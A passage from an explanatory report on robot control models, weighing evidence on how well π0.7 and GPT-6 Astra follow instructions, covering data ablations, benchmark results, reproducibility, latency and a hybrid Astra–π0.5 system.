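One experiment gives cleaner evidence than RT-1's comparison that varied data matters. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of the robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. Both had the same amount of data, but the second did significantly better on the short new tasks. However, the experiment measured success on new tasks, not whether the robot obeys a changed instruction. They also didn't retrain π0.7 without the subtask text or the subgoal images, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the improvement over π0.5 and π0.6.

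### How far to trust the results

Physical Intelligence chose the tasks, ran the robots and compared π0.7 with its own older models. It published the scoring rules, so readers can see the weakness of the microwave score. But another team might get quite different results, as happened with Octo.

π0.7's developers report success rates that often exceed 90% on practised tasks and range from 60% to 80% on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot. One unseen combination was folding a T-shirt with two heavy industrial arms for which they had no folding data. With generated images, π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who had folded shirts with the smaller training robot but never with these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. This is impressive transfer between robots, but it is a weak test of instruction following because a flat shirt on a table leaves little doubt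 about the task.

In tests of practised skills (making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes), the general π0.7 matched versions of its predecessor that the company had specialized for each task. This result bears on instruction neglect because many policies stop using their instructions when developers fine-tune them on one task. Developers often do this because the general version isn't good enough, so they can skip the step if it is.

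Outside researchers would have trouble reproducing the training. In *π0.7*, a Chinese summary of the paper, OpenMOSS reported finding no official code repository or complete list of the data. Running Physical Intelligence's models is easier, because in October 2026 the company opened a beta service that lets others fine-tune its latest models and run them on their own robots. Researchers could use such a service to repeat the reversed tasks, or to fine-tune a model on one task per scene and see whether it starts to neglect its instructions.

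### Language models that move the arm themselves

General-purpose language models are already good at understanding requests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and people soon found that it could control robot arms by specifying exact gripper positions, whereas earlier language models had mostly given high-level instructions and left the movements to another system. According to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Astra briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of the specialized models π0.5 and MolmoAct2.

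*RoboDojo* (2026) includes eight tasks with unseen task specifications, which require practised skills in a different context. Results on these would be more relevant here than the overall ranking, because a high rank on a benchmark doesn't by itself show that a model follows instructions well, as LIBERO demonstrates.

A few studies come closer to measuring instruction following. The most direct is Li and colleagues' test with several candidate objects, where an agent using GPT-6 did far better than the trained policies. Toropov's *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 90% of trials on the harder of two object-selection tests with a two-armed robot, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. The test comes from Toloka, which sells AI training data, and its main comparison doesn't include a VLA. Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities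 of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports 92% success on RxR, a navigation benchmark where a robot follows a route described in words.

Other evaluations don't separate instruction following from the other skills a robot needs. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) had language models practise ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, then tested them in new rooms with changed task details, letting them keep their notes and code. Anthropic combined results from many robots and tasks into one score, on which its Mythos Preview model reached 0.389 and the older Claude Opus 4 reached 0.115. Both tests can show that models are getting better at controlling robots, but a trial may fail for reasons unrelated to the instruction.

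Astra's failures seem to come more from movement than from misunderstanding. In tests described in Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. Both requests are easy to understand, but the second needs much finer control. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) also summarizes a RoboDojo evaluation that found strengths in understanding and limitations in precise control. OpenVLA-OFT showed nearly the opposite problem on LIBERO-CF, where it moved smoothly but completed the wrong task.

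The model is also very slow. In one of Galbot's simulations, 30 seconds of humanoid movement took 250 calls to Astra, averaging almost 40 seconds each. The calls took about 2.8 hours in total, and the simulator had to pause during each one. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra won't take over everything in robotics because it is too slow and doesn't react well enough to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on board a robot.

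Galbot combined the two kinds of model by having Astra correct the target and bring the arm into position before π0.5 carried out the movement. The combination succeeded in 48% of trials on a subset of RoboDojo. As with π0.7's world model, a second system interprets the request and gives the motor policy something more concrete to follow than the original words.
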